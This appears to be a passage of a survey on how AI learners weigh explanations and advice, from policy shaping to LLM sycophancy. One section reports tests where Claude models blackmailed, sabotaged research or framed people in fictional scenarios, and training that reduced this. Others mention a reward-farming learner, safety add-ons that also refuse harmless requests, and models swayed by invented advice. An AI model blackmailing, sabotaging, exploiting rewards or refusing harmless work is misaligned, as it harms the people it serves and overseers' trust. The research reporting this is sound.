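People's descriptions may teach a model something that computer-written ones don't. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (2022), Kumar, Correa and colleagues asked people to describe patterns of red squares on small grids. People's descriptions were shorter than computer-written lists of coordinates because they used more abstract concepts. The researchers then trained models to uncover hidden patterns while also predicting a numerical summary of a description. People's descriptions passed on human expectations, which were right for only some patterns, so models trained with them did better on patterns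 that people find easy but worse on control patterns that people find hard.

### When explanations make no difference

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, classify methods by how they use the explanation. It can be an *input* that the model reads when making a prediction, a *target* that the model learns to produce, or a *prior* that favours some models over others before the examples are taken into account. In this scheme, penalties on marked features and rules for labelling new data are priors, while the sentences that Lampinen's learners predicted are targets.

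Their own method stored explanations of past examples and, for each new case, retrieved those that seemed relevant and used them as inputs. They first tried it on an artificial task in which the label for a list of numbers depended on which of two numbers appeared more often. A code at the start of each list determined which two to count, and a program supplied explanations that identified them. With 5,000 examples, accuracy was about 62% without explanations and over 98% with them. Without explanations, ten times as many examples raised accuracy only to 87%.

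The same method produced no significant improvement on three real datasets. In one of them, the task was to judge whether a second sentence followed from a first. One pair had a first sentence about a baby playing with a guitar and a second about a blonde baby, and the written explanation was "Not all babies are blonde." A language model presumably already had that information.

Hase and Bansal list six conditions for explanations to help a model. An explanation must supply something the model cannot easily infer from the case alone. It must also be relevant to other cases, share some recognisable feature with them, and take a form the model can interpret. The part of the system that finds explanations and the part that uses them must each work reasonably well before the other starts training. They concluded that at least one condition was not met on the real datasets, but could not say which.

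They also tested the problem from the hospital records, with two features that always agreed during training. Explanations that named the right pair of numbers did not help, and accuracy on new cases was around 75%. A model gets this score if it answers yes whenever either feature is present. The features agree in half of the new cases, and the model gets all of those right and half of the others. The model could fit all the training labels without learning what the explanations meant, so training did not push it to use them.

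Lampinen and colleagues got the opposite result in a similar situation by using explanations as targets. They found no benefit from using explanations as inputs, perhaps because a learner can ignore an input more easily than something it has to predict. But earlier text-based studies that used explanations as targets found no improvement in accuracy, so neither approach is always better.

Hase and Bansal used RoBERTa, a model from 2019. They expected larger language models to need fewer explanations, because these models would store more knowledge, but also to interpret explanations better. Modern models can already act on written comments, so the form of the comment may matter more.

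### A critique that follows the learner's own steps

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested this on maths problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B in three ways. The first used GRPO with right-or-wrong scores. The other two used self-distillation, one with a correct reference solution as the extra information and the other with a critique of the model's own attempt.

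QwQ-32B, a much larger model with access to the reference solution, wrote the critiques. It copied the learner's correct steps word for word, pointed out the first mistake, corrected that step, and finished the solution in the learner's notation. The table shows the results on 30 test problems, with 12 answers to each.

| Measure | Score only | Reference solution | Matched critique |
|---|---|---|---|
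| Average accuracy | 19.72% | 30.56% | 35.83% |
| Most common answer is correct | 26.67% | 43.33% | 56.67% |
| At least one answer is correct | 76.67% | 86.67% | 90.00% |

Average accuracy was 16.11 points higher with the critique than with the score, and 5.27 points higher than with the reference solution. To explain the second gap, Kara and Ersoy looked at how each kind of information changed the probability of every token the learner had written. Suppose the learner calls an unknown quantity x, with a probability of 0.8, while the reference solution calls it n. With that solution in the prompt, the probability of x might fall to 0.2. The training signal is then ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.4, which discourages a valid choice. A critique that copies the learner's line might raise the probability to 0.95, for a signal of +0.17. If the learner then writes an arithmetic error that had a probability of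 0.7, and the critique's corrected step lowers this to 0.05, the signal is −2.6.

The invented numbers follow the pattern in their examples, where reference solutions produced negative signals across almost the whole answer, even when it was correct. Matched critiques reinforced the correct steps and produced a sharp negative signal after the mistake.

The wording of the critique had a large effect. If it only stated that a step was correct, without copying it, the signal on correct steps became negative again. If it quoted the mistake before correcting it, the signal reinforced the mistake. Kara and Ersoy suggest this happens because language models tend to repeat sequences from their prompts. Some of the critique's advantage may therefore come from copied text and a corrected step rather than from the reason it gives. The experiment did not test a matched correction without the reason.

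The test was also small, and the 5.27-point advantage amounts to 19 more correct answers out of 360. Kara and Ersoy used the same test problems to choose the best saved version of each model, and they chose separately for each measure. They had also selected problems that the untrained model usually got wrong, where a score alone gives little information. Critiques also take more work, because every new attempt needs its own, while a reference solution can be reused across many training runs.

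### Instructions and descriptions

A teacher can guide future behaviour by saying what to do or what is valuable. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, call these *instructions* and *descriptions*, and compare them in a mushroom-picking game. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value, blue subtracts 2, and red changes nothing. Spots add 1, stripes subtract 1, and having no pattern changes nothing. There are nine kinds of mushroom, and each patch offers three of them.

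Suppose the first patch contains a spotted red mushroom, a striped red one and a plain blue one. The guide can see this patch but not the later ones. The table gives the average value of the mushroom the learner picks if the learner follows the guide's words literally and chooses at random when they do not apply.

| The guide's words | This patch | An average later patch |
|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1 | 0.25 |
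| "Spots are worth 1" | 1 | 0.64 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.67 | 1.29 |

The instruction is useful later only when another spotted red mushroom appears, which happens in a third of patches. The description of green is useless in this patch but applies to about three quarters of later ones. Over four patches, the description of green yields about 3.2 in total, compared with 2.9 for the description of spots and 1.75 for the instruction. A description can often identify the best of only three mushrooms as well as an instruction can, but instructions have a clearer advantage in the present patch when there are more choices.

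Sumers and colleagues then asked 99 people to advise imaginary tourists. Most people gave instructions to tourists who would visit one mushroom patch and descriptions to those who would visit two or four. A learner can use this habit to interpret advice. An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking mainly of the mushrooms in view, while a description suggests that the guide was giving a rule for later patches.

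Learners that relied only on their own experience lost an average of 12.14 points over 25 picks, compared with always picking the best mushroom. Adding a guide's advice and taking it literally reduced this loss to 10.23 points. Working out what the guide probably valued reduced it to 9.55, or 9.42 if the learner was told how many patches the guide had in mind. The guides were real people, but they chose their advice from menus, and every learner already had the correct meaning of each phrase. The guides preferred true descriptions to exaggerated ones, even when an exaggeration would have led a literal learner to better mushrooms.

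### Training on the reasons behind rules

AI companies face a similar choice when they teach a language model how to behave. They can train it on examples of good conduct alone, or add the reasons for that conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The tests put a model in fictional situations where it could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of cases.

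The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then instructed the assistant to consider ethics, openness and established rules, generated new responses, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but it discussed why more often in the new ones. Training on the best version lowered the rate to about 3%.

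In another dataset, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice based on Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should think and behave. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced the rate to about 1%. Reaching the same rate with scenarios like those in the test took about 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated assessment of misconduct. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

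The most important step in making the advice data was having a Claude model reread each answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it, so the comparison between the two sets of good behaviour is better evidence of what the reasons add. Even in that comparison, training on responses that discuss ethics may have taught the model to reason aloud before acting, which could explain some of the improvement.

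Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories that showed AIs behaving well and gave the characters' reasons. In one experiment, this lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the documents were not about blackmail. In tests on a smaller Claude model, the benefits of constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

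Models wrote nearly all of this training material, so the results are weak evidence of how well people's own explanations would work. The same is true of *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which adapts the approach to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. There, Claude models wrote the documents and questions and judged the answers, while gpt-oss-20b wrote its own training answers with a constitution in its prompt.

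Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) found in *Constitutional adapters* that principles can carry over to requests absent from a model's training. They trained small add-ons to language models on computer-written texts based on a constitution. The training included no harmful requests or attempts to bypass safeguards, but the add-ons still made models better at resisting such attempts, especially in long conversations, where they worked better than instructions in the prompt. An operator can adjust the add-ons' strength, but raising it also makes the model less willing to help with harmless requests.

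## How much weight should advice get against what the learner has already learned?

Advice often comes without a reason. Suppose a triage model is 75% sure that a patient should go home, and a doctor who is right in 70% of such cases says "admit". The doctor's advice is informative, so the model should become less confident. But it should still favor sending the patient home, because the doctor's reliability is lower than the model's confidence. By Bayes' rule, the model should now be 56% sure that the patient should go home.

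### Adding up the evidence

A confidence of 75% in going home means odds of 3 to 1 for going home over admission. The doctor says "admit" in 70% of the cases where admission is right and in 30% of those where going home is right, so the advice favours admission by 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 to 1. Dividing 3 by 2.33 leaves odds of about 1.29 to 1 for going home, which is a confidence of 56%.

Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction. If p is the learner's confidence in B and r is the reliability of an adviser who says A, then

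new log-odds of B = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(r / (1 − r))

Here the log-odds that the learner's choice is right are 1.10 − 0.85 = 0.25, where 0.85 is the weight of the advice. That weight is 0 for an adviser who is right half the time, 0.85 at 70%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. With two options and equal stakes, a single adviser changes the choice only if r, the adviser's chance of being right, is larger than p, the learner's confidence in its own choice.

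Both inputs have to be accurate. If the model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 75%, the calculation should start from 60%. The doctor's advice then lowers the confidence in B to 39%, and the model should admit the patient. The number of options also matters. Suppose there are four treatments and the doctor's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong ones. When B is right, the doctor recommends A only 10% of the time, so advice with the same 70% reliability favours A over B by 7 to 1.

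### When advisers copy each other

Suppose a second doctor, also 70% reliable, agrees that the patient needs admission. If the two doctors judged independently, the learner subtracts another 0.85. The log-odds fall from 0.25 to −0.60, confidence in B falls to about 36%, and the choice flips. But if the second doctor copied the first one's note, the second opinion adds no new information and confidence should stay at 56%.

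Real advisers often copy some of the time and judge independently the rest. If the second doctor copies half the time and otherwise judges independently, the chance of agreement is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 when A is right and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 when B is right. The second opinion then favours A by only 0.85/0.65 ≈ 1.31 to 1, which leaves the learner almost evenly split between A and B.

One person can cause the same double counting by repeating a remark. Ten independent approvals from a 70% reliable teacher would raise a 50% probability to 99.98%, but ten repetitions of one opinion should raise it only to 70%, the same as hearing it once. An adviser can also share errors with the learner. If a doctor's belief that asthmatics do well comes from the same hospital records that misled the model, the doctor's agreement should not make the model any more confident.

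### Policy shaping

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, applied Bayes' rule to a reinforcement learner whose teacher says only "right" or "wrong" after an action. They treated each remark as evidence about which action is best, instead of turning it into a reward. Their *consistency*, C, is the probability that a remark is correct. For each action in each situation, the learner keeps a count, Δ, of approvals minus disapprovals. On the feedback alone, the probability that the action is a good one is

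C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

In log-odds this is Δ × ln(C / (1 − C)), so with C = 0.7 every net approval adds the familiar 0.85.

The learner then multiplies each action's probability under the feedback by its probability under the learner's own policy, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. In the three-cell corridor, suppose unlucky early runs have led the learner to give "left" a probability of 0.75 in cell B. The teacher has approved "right" twice and disapproved of it once, so Δ is 1 and the feedback gives "right" 0.7 and "left" 0.3. The products are 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 for "right" and 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225 for "left". After rescaling, "left" has a probability of 56%, as in the triage case. For more than two actions, Griffith and colleagues assumed that only one is best, so approval of one action also counts against the others.

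Multiplication gives the right answer only if the two sources are independent and the policy's probabilities measure how likely each action is to be the best. Many policies' probabilities do not measure this. For example, a learner that explores at random 5% of the time may give its highest-rated action a probability of 95% even when it has almost no evidence. Griffith and colleagues therefore used a version of Q-learning that keeps a range of plausible values for every action, samples from these ranges, and counts how often each action has the highest value. This learner still became confident too quickly, so they added an exploration setting and tuned it by hand.

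They tested the method on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. A person first labelled the best action in every state, and a program used these labels to give feedback at a chosen frequency and error rate. The table compares policy shaping with the three methods from Knox and Stone's work. Scores are gains over an unadvised learner during 300 games, scaled by the maximum possible reward. In the ideal case, the program commented on every action and was always right. In the moderate case, it commented half the time and was right 80% of the time. The last column covers all eight tests, some of which used rare feedback or feedback that was only 55% correct.

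| Method | Pac-Man, ideal | Frogger, ideal | Pac-Man, moderate | Frogger, moderate | Lowest score in eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy shaping | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 | −2.87 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 | −0.47 |

Policy shaping was not always the best method, but it never did much worse than having no teacher. The other methods need someone to set the size of the bonus and how fast it fades, and the best settings depend on the teacher. In Pac-Man, a large bonus helped action biasing when 80% of the feedback was correct. When only 55% was correct, the same bonus made learning far slower than it was without advice, and the best bonus was zero. The best settings also depend on the size of the task. In a larger Frogger game with 33,360 labelled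 states, policy shaping still helped, while the other three methods, with their settings unchanged, made almost no difference.

In these comparisons, policy shaping used the teacher's true consistency, which nobody would know for a real person. When the true value was 0.8 and the learner assumed 0.55, it gained almost nothing from the feedback. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these games. But Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating consistency can produce a worse final policy, especially if feedback is rare, because the learner may not get enough later feedback to cancel an early mistake.

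### Twenty-six human teachers

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues replaced the program with 26 volunteers, who watched videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for correct actions and another for bad ones. The researchers assumed a consistency of 0.7 for everyone. On two boards, learners without a teacher averaged 426 and 354 points over 1,000 games. They averaged 444 and 372 with feedback from a program that had learned one winning strategy, and 462 and 413 with feedback from people.

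The people did better because they approved of several strategies, while the program marked every departure from its own strategy as wrong, even when the move was another good way to win. The program's errors were therefore not random, and the single number C could not describe them.

The volunteers were silent about 30% of the time. Treating silence as approval improved learning, even when the researchers had told people that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. This may not hold elsewhere, because most moves in the videos were better than random ones, and approving all of them helped more than disapproving of all of them. The volunteers also rated fixed recordings before any learning began, so the experiment does not show how people would teach a learner whose behaviour changes in response. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge the double-counting problem too. Their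 formula treats each remark as independent, but a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again.

### Learning reliability from outcomes

A learner can estimate an adviser's reliability by comparing the advice with what happens later. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) treats reliability as another hidden fact about the world. The learner considers five types of adviser, from type 0, who suggests actions at random, to type 10, who almost always suggests the best action. An adviser of type λ suggests an action with probability proportional to e^(λ × value), where value is the action's expected reward.

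If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, an adviser of type 0 suggests each a third of the time, and an adviser of type 1 suggests them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If the learner initially thinks the two types are equally likely, a suggestion of the worst action raises the probability that the adviser is type 0 to 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.09) ≈ 79%, while a suggestion of the best action lowers it to 33%.

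Usually the learner does not yet know which action is best, so it updates its estimates of the situation and of the adviser together. If an adviser says a target is to the north, the learner raises the probability that the target is there, and also the probability of the combination "target in the north, good adviser". If it later finds the target in the south, it rules out that combination and lowers its estimate of the adviser's reliability.

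One test was a game of tag in which the learner chases a target it cannot see. The advisers were programs of types 1, 2 and 5. The table shows average reward per round, where numbers closer to zero are better.

| Learner | Adviser of type 1 | Type 2 | Type 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives no advice | −10.7 | −10.7 | −10.7 |
| Always follows the advice | −13.7 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| Assumes that the adviser is type 5 | −9.7 | −5.1 | −2.8 |
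| Estimates the type | −8.0 | −5.0 | −2.8 |

A learner that gave the advice the right weight benefited even from the poor adviser, but one that always obeyed that adviser did worse than a learner with no adviser. The learner that estimated the type did about as well as one that was given the true type from the start.

Advisers can also get better or worse, for instance when they tire. Asmar and Kochenderfer handled this by having the learner assume a 5% chance at each step that the adviser's type had changed. When good advice turned bad partway through, this learner recovered quickly, while one that assumed a fixed type took much longer. The drawback is that without new advice, the learner's estimate drifts almost all the way to equal probabilities for the five types within about 33 steps, roughly the length of one round.

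A simpler adviser, which gave hints only when the target was near certain walls, still improved the learner's results even though it did not match any of the five types. But these learners already had a complete model of the game and were uncertain only about the target's position and the adviser. A triage model with incorrect information about which treatments work would judge its advisers by the wrong standard.

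### Learning reliability from disagreement

Sometimes nobody finds out the right answer. For example, a patient who went home and recovered might have recovered in hospital too. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of people who record facts about patients without knowing the true facts. Their method alternates between two steps. The first uses current estimates of each person's reliability to estimate the probability of each possible answer. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate each person's reliability. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the same steps for language models that label data.

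Suppose three doctors each answer 20 yes-or-no questions. They all agree on 14. Dr Xu and Dr Young are each outvoted once, and Dr Zimmer four times. If the majority is always right, their reliabilities are 95%, 95% and 80%. But with those reliabilities, the log-odds rule gives the majority that outvoted Dr Xu only an 80% chance of being right, because it includes Dr Zimmer, compared with 99% for the majorities that outvoted Dr Zimmer. Re-estimating the reliabilities with these probabilities lowers Dr Zimmer's to 78%, and further rounds hardly change it.

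The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true answer. This matters when, for example, a cautious doctor rarely misses a dangerous case but often calls a safe one dangerous. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated labellers whose mistakes depended on the true category. With three labellers per item, majority voting recovered 79.4% of the labels and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1%, while a vote that gave each labeller a single weight did no better than majority voting. Another extension, GLAD, assigns each question a difficulty, so even a good adviser may be little better than chance on a very hard one.

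The method has to assume that most advisers are better than chance, because agreement alone doesn't show who is right. In the three-doctor example, the answers fit equally well if the majority was wrong every time and the reliabilities are 5%, 5% and 22%. The method also assumes that the advisers' mistakes are independent given the true answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models share an error, the method can count their agreement on a false claim as evidence that the claim is true. If three of four doctors trained at a hospital where asthmatics always did well, the method could rate those three highly and give the fourth a low rating for correctly disagreeing with them.

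### Checking advisers against the learner's own estimates

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, used both feedback and the learner's own experience to estimate consistency for policy shaping. For a single action, the estimate is

C = (P₁ × approvals + P₀ × disapprovals) / total remarks

where P₁ is the probability that the action is the best one and P₀ is the probability that it is not. If the learner is 90% sure of an action that the teacher has approved twice and rejected eight times, C is (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8) / 10 = 0.26. The learner repeats the calculation with the new C and averages the results over many situations.

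In Pac-Man, eight simulated teachers with consistencies from 0.2 to 0.9 each commented about a fifth of the time. The learner's estimates of these consistencies settled at the true values, and it earned more than a learner that assumed 0.8 for every teacher. A teacher with a consistency of 0.2 was about as useful as one with 0.8. Their weights, −1.39 and +1.39, differ only in sign, so the learner can do the opposite of what the 0.2 teacher recommends.

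The same reversal is dangerous when the learner is confidently wrong. Suppose a triage model assigns a 90% probability to the claim that asthmatics should go home, and a doctor objects eight times out of ten. The model's first estimate of the doctor's consistency is 0.26, and repeating the calculation lowers it to about 0.20. From then on, the model would count each objection as evidence *for* sending asthmatics home. Averaging over other patients limits the damage if the doctor and the model mostly agree about them. But averaging also hides unreliability that occurs only in certain situations, and Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating consistency separately for groups of situations.

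### A poor way to choose an adviser

A learner's total reward under an adviser may be a simple but unreliable measure of the adviser's quality. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) gave a learner five teachers, all programs trained to reach the same corner of a grid but with different rewards. The learner chose the teacher under which it had earned the most total reward. It picked a "conservative" teacher, trained with a reward of 5 for reaching the goal, 93.16% of the time, and the teacher with a goal reward of 100 only 1.49% of the time.

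Mesto and Cruz interpret this as a preference for caution that could make robots safer. The selection rule is a more likely cause. Early on, the learner rarely reaches the goal, so its totals consist mostly of small penalties for each step. Once one teacher has a lead, the learner keeps choosing it and the lead grows. Small penalties don't fully explain the result, though, because the learner seldom chose another teacher whose step penalty was one-fifth of the conservative teacher's. The conservative teacher's goal reward and step penalty were also exactly half those of the "balanced" teacher. Halving every reward leaves the best route unchanged, so choosing one of those two teachers over the other is not evidence of a preference for caution.

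In a second experiment, the goal kept moving and the learner followed a teacher's advice whenever it was available. Wrong advice always named the worst action. Teachers gave no clear benefit unless they were available at least 60% of the time and right at least 60% of the time. That threshold depends on how the learner used the advice as well as on the advice's quality, since a learner that estimated reliability could have given a poor teacher's advice less weight.

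### Why advice should usually fade

Bayes' rule does not lower an adviser's weight over time. Advice from a doctor who is 80% reliable shifts the log-odds by 1.39 on the first day and on the thousandth. The advice usually loses influence because the learner's own evidence grows.

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) builds this into policy shaping by describing the learner's estimate of each action's value as a bell curve, whose width shrinks with the square root of the number of times the learner has tried the action. Suppose B looks better than A by 1 point, and the results of single tries have a standard deviation of 5. After four tries of each, the learner's estimated probability that B is better is only 61%, and the doctor's advice in favour of A lowers it to 28%. After 100 tries of each, the probability is 92%,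 and the same advice lowers it to 75%.

This is a better guide than a fixed schedule because it depends on how much the learner has tried in that situation, and a learner can have plenty of experience with common cases but little with rare ones. But the width of the curve measures only chance variation. Data from thousands more asthmatics treated in intensive care would narrow the curve without correcting the triage model's mistake, so the doctor's advice should not fade in that case.

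### A teacher for failed questions only

*I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied self-distillation with the correct solution in the teacher's prompt. The solution is reliable, but the teacher's weight still matters because its word-by-word advice can be a poor guide to earning reward. The teacher may favour one style of solution when several would work, and it has to continue from whatever mistakes the learner has already written. Its parameters are also a moving average of the learner's, so the two share systematic errors.

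Zhang and colleagues use a simple model to show what happens if such a teacher keeps a constant weight. Suppose training adjusts a single number, θ. Reward is highest at θ = 0, but the teacher's guidance pulls towards θ = b. With a teacher weight of λ, training minimises

½θ² + λ × ½(θ − b)²

The minimum is at θ = b × λ/(1 + λ). If b is 10 and λ is 0.25, training stops at 2 and the remaining reward loss is ½ × 2² = 2. If λ is 1, it stops at 5 and the loss is 12.5. Only reducing λ or the teacher's bias removes this error, so more training does not help. The model describes a small region around the best setting, so it explains how the problem can arise but does not predict its size in a real network.

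Their solution uses the teacher only when the learner fails on its own. The learner writes 16 answers to each question. If at least one is correct, it trains on all 16 with GRPO. If all 16 are wrong, GRPO gives no signal, so the learner trains on the teacher's guidance instead. MulFeRL uses the same condition for verbal feedback.

If each of the 16 answers is independently correct with probability p, the probability that all of them are wrong is (1 − p)^16, which is 18.5% when p is 0.1, 2.8% when p is 0.2 and 0.3% when p is 0.3. The teacher therefore has less influence on each question as the learner improves on it. In training on biology questions, the share of questions where every answer was wrong fell from about 22% at step 50 to 3% at step 350.

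The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B on science questions. SRPO is a variant that sends each wrong answer to the teacher even when another answer to the same question is right.

| Method | Biology | Materials | Chemistry | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no teacher | 32.12% | 70.74% | 62.92% | 60.88% | 56.67% |
| SDPO, teacher for every answer | 45.93% | 71.41% | 76.64% | 68.98% | 65.74% |
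| SRPO, teacher for each wrong answer | 44.27% | 72.94% | 78.69% | 68.12% | 66.01% |
| I-SDPO, teacher only when all fail | 50.25% | 74.53% | 81.16% | 75.31% | 70.31% |

I-SDPO's 13.6-point gain over GRPO is large, but its 4.3-point lead over SRPO is less certain. In a separate comparison with apparently identical settings, I-SDPO scored only 67.42% in physics, which lowered its average to 68.16%. Its average also varied between 66.59% and 70.31% depending on how many of the teacher's most probable tokens the learner copied.

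Zhang and colleagues tested one model on one benchmark. Self-distillation already helped on science questions of this kind, but Kim and colleagues found that it harmed reasoning on varied maths problems. The rule also needs an automatic way to check that every answer has failed.

### Advice that never lost its weight

*Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where sensible advice caused harm. In a simplified version of the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. With the enemies removed, the learner could find a near-optimal policy by itself. The researchers then added the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" and raised the stored value of going up. The learner began climbing down ladders and back up to collect the inflated value again.

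The advice was correct for a kangaroo on its way to the top, but the learner treated the advised action as valuable in itself. Potential-based bonuses prevent this kind of failure. In Golivand and colleagues' general method, the chance of following advice can decrease over time, but whenever the learner takes an advised action, the method sets that action's value at least slightly above that of every alternative, so the learner cannot discover from experience that the advice is wrong.

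The reported effect is milder than the description suggests. The researchers compared the learned policies with a list of good rules written by GPT-5. Without enemies, the policies followed all three rules when the learner had no help, only the ladder advice, or only extra rewards. They followed just two when the learner had both.

### What uncertain advice is worth

Advisers can also say how sure they are. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, tested this on a frozen lake of 12 by 12 cells, where the learner had to reach a goal without falling into holes. Before training, an adviser rated some cells from −2 to +2. The system split each rating into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and combined them with the learner's starting policy.

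For a rating of +2, the combination step works like Bayes' rule with advice that favours the move by 1/u to 1, where u is the uncertainty. At u = 0.5, the advice favours the move by 2 to 1, which makes it slightly weaker evidence than a 70% reliable doctor's opinion. If the learner gives each of four moves a probability of 25%, this rating raises the probability of moving onto the goal to 40%, which drops to 35% when the four probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. At u = 0.8, the final probability is only 28%.

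The table shows total reward over 10,000 attempts, each worth 1 if the learner reached the goal. The unadvised learner earned 698.

| Uncertainty | Program rates every cell | Person rates 10% of cells | Person rates 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

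The gains over the unadvised learner were statistically significant up to an uncertainty of 0.4, but not at 0.6 or above. At low uncertainty, a person's ratings of a few cells were almost as useful as ratings of the whole lake, presumably because the person chose the cells that mattered most.

The person giving advice was one of the researchers and had a complete map of the lake. The researchers set the uncertainty artificially, so the ratings were presumably just as accurate at an uncertainty of 0.8 as at 0. The falling rewards therefore measure what a learner loses when it gives good advice too little weight. A test of real uncertainty would need advisers who make more mistakes when they say they are less sure.

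## How do language models weigh human advice in practice?

A language model receives advice as text in its prompt, and the weight it gives that advice depends on how it was trained to use such text. It has no explicit rule for weighing advice, unlike a learner that uses policy shaping. Researchers can measure the weight by asking the model a question, adding advice and recording how much the answer changes.

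### Stubborn and easily swayed

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. A second prompt then introduced a fictional adviser, described as another language model with a stated accuracy from 50% to 100%, and asked for a final choice. The adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. The second prompt either showed the model its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". The researchers calculated the model's confidence from its output probabilities and compared each change in confidence with the one Bayes' rule prescribes.

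Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the prompt showed its first answer and in 32.5% when it did not. These averages include cases where the adviser agreed or gave no answer. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% with the first answer shown and 85.0% without it.

The model rarely changed its answer when it could see that answer, but it also gave opposing advice far too much weight. When its first answer was hidden, disagreement lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount, while agreement raised it by only about 1.1 times. Even disagreement from an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50%, which should carry no weight, changed the answer more than half the time unless the model's confidence was above 77%. When the stated accuracy was 70%, that threshold rose to 96%. By Bayes' rule, the thresholds should have been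 50% and 70%.

Both findings can hold because they come from separate, opposing effects. Showing the model its own answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, even without any advice. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Under Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall by 17 points, to 63%. With the answer hidden, its confidence falls 2.58 times as far, to 37%, and it switches answers. With the answer shown, its confidence falls about twice as far as it should, by 34 points, but seeing the answer adds 21, so it ends at 67% and keeps its answer.

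The 67% is close to correct only because two errors nearly cancel. The measured averages show the same pattern, with confidence after opposing advice 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was shown.

Showing the model its first answer made no significant difference when the prompt attributed that answer to a different model. Simple copying does not explain the boost from seeing its own answer. In an easy task about even numbers, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one, and the model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time.

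GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to their visible answers. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the effect that Kumaran and colleagues measured also appears in newer models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied eleven more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. On moral questions, models that could see their earlier answer in the conversation changed it much less often than they would have if they had answered afresh.

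### What the word "expert" is worth

Kumaran and colleagues told the model how accurate its adviser was, but people usually give only a description, such as "my doctor" or "a friend". *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested how much such labels matter by attributing the same answers to friends, human experts or other language models. Again, the advice was invented for the experiment. Each answer had a 50% chance of being correct, so no label deserved more weight than another.

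The experiments tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on yes-or-no questions. In the first experiment, up to nine advisers all gave the same answer. In the second, two advisers, one a person and the other a language model, gave opposite answers. The last two columns of the table show how often the tested model switched to the person's answer when it changed the answer it had given without advice.

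| Task | Matches nine wrong experts | Matches nine wrong models | Switches to the expert, not the model | Switches to the friend, not the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 91.2% | 39.8% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 37.9% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% | 81.3% | 27.9% |

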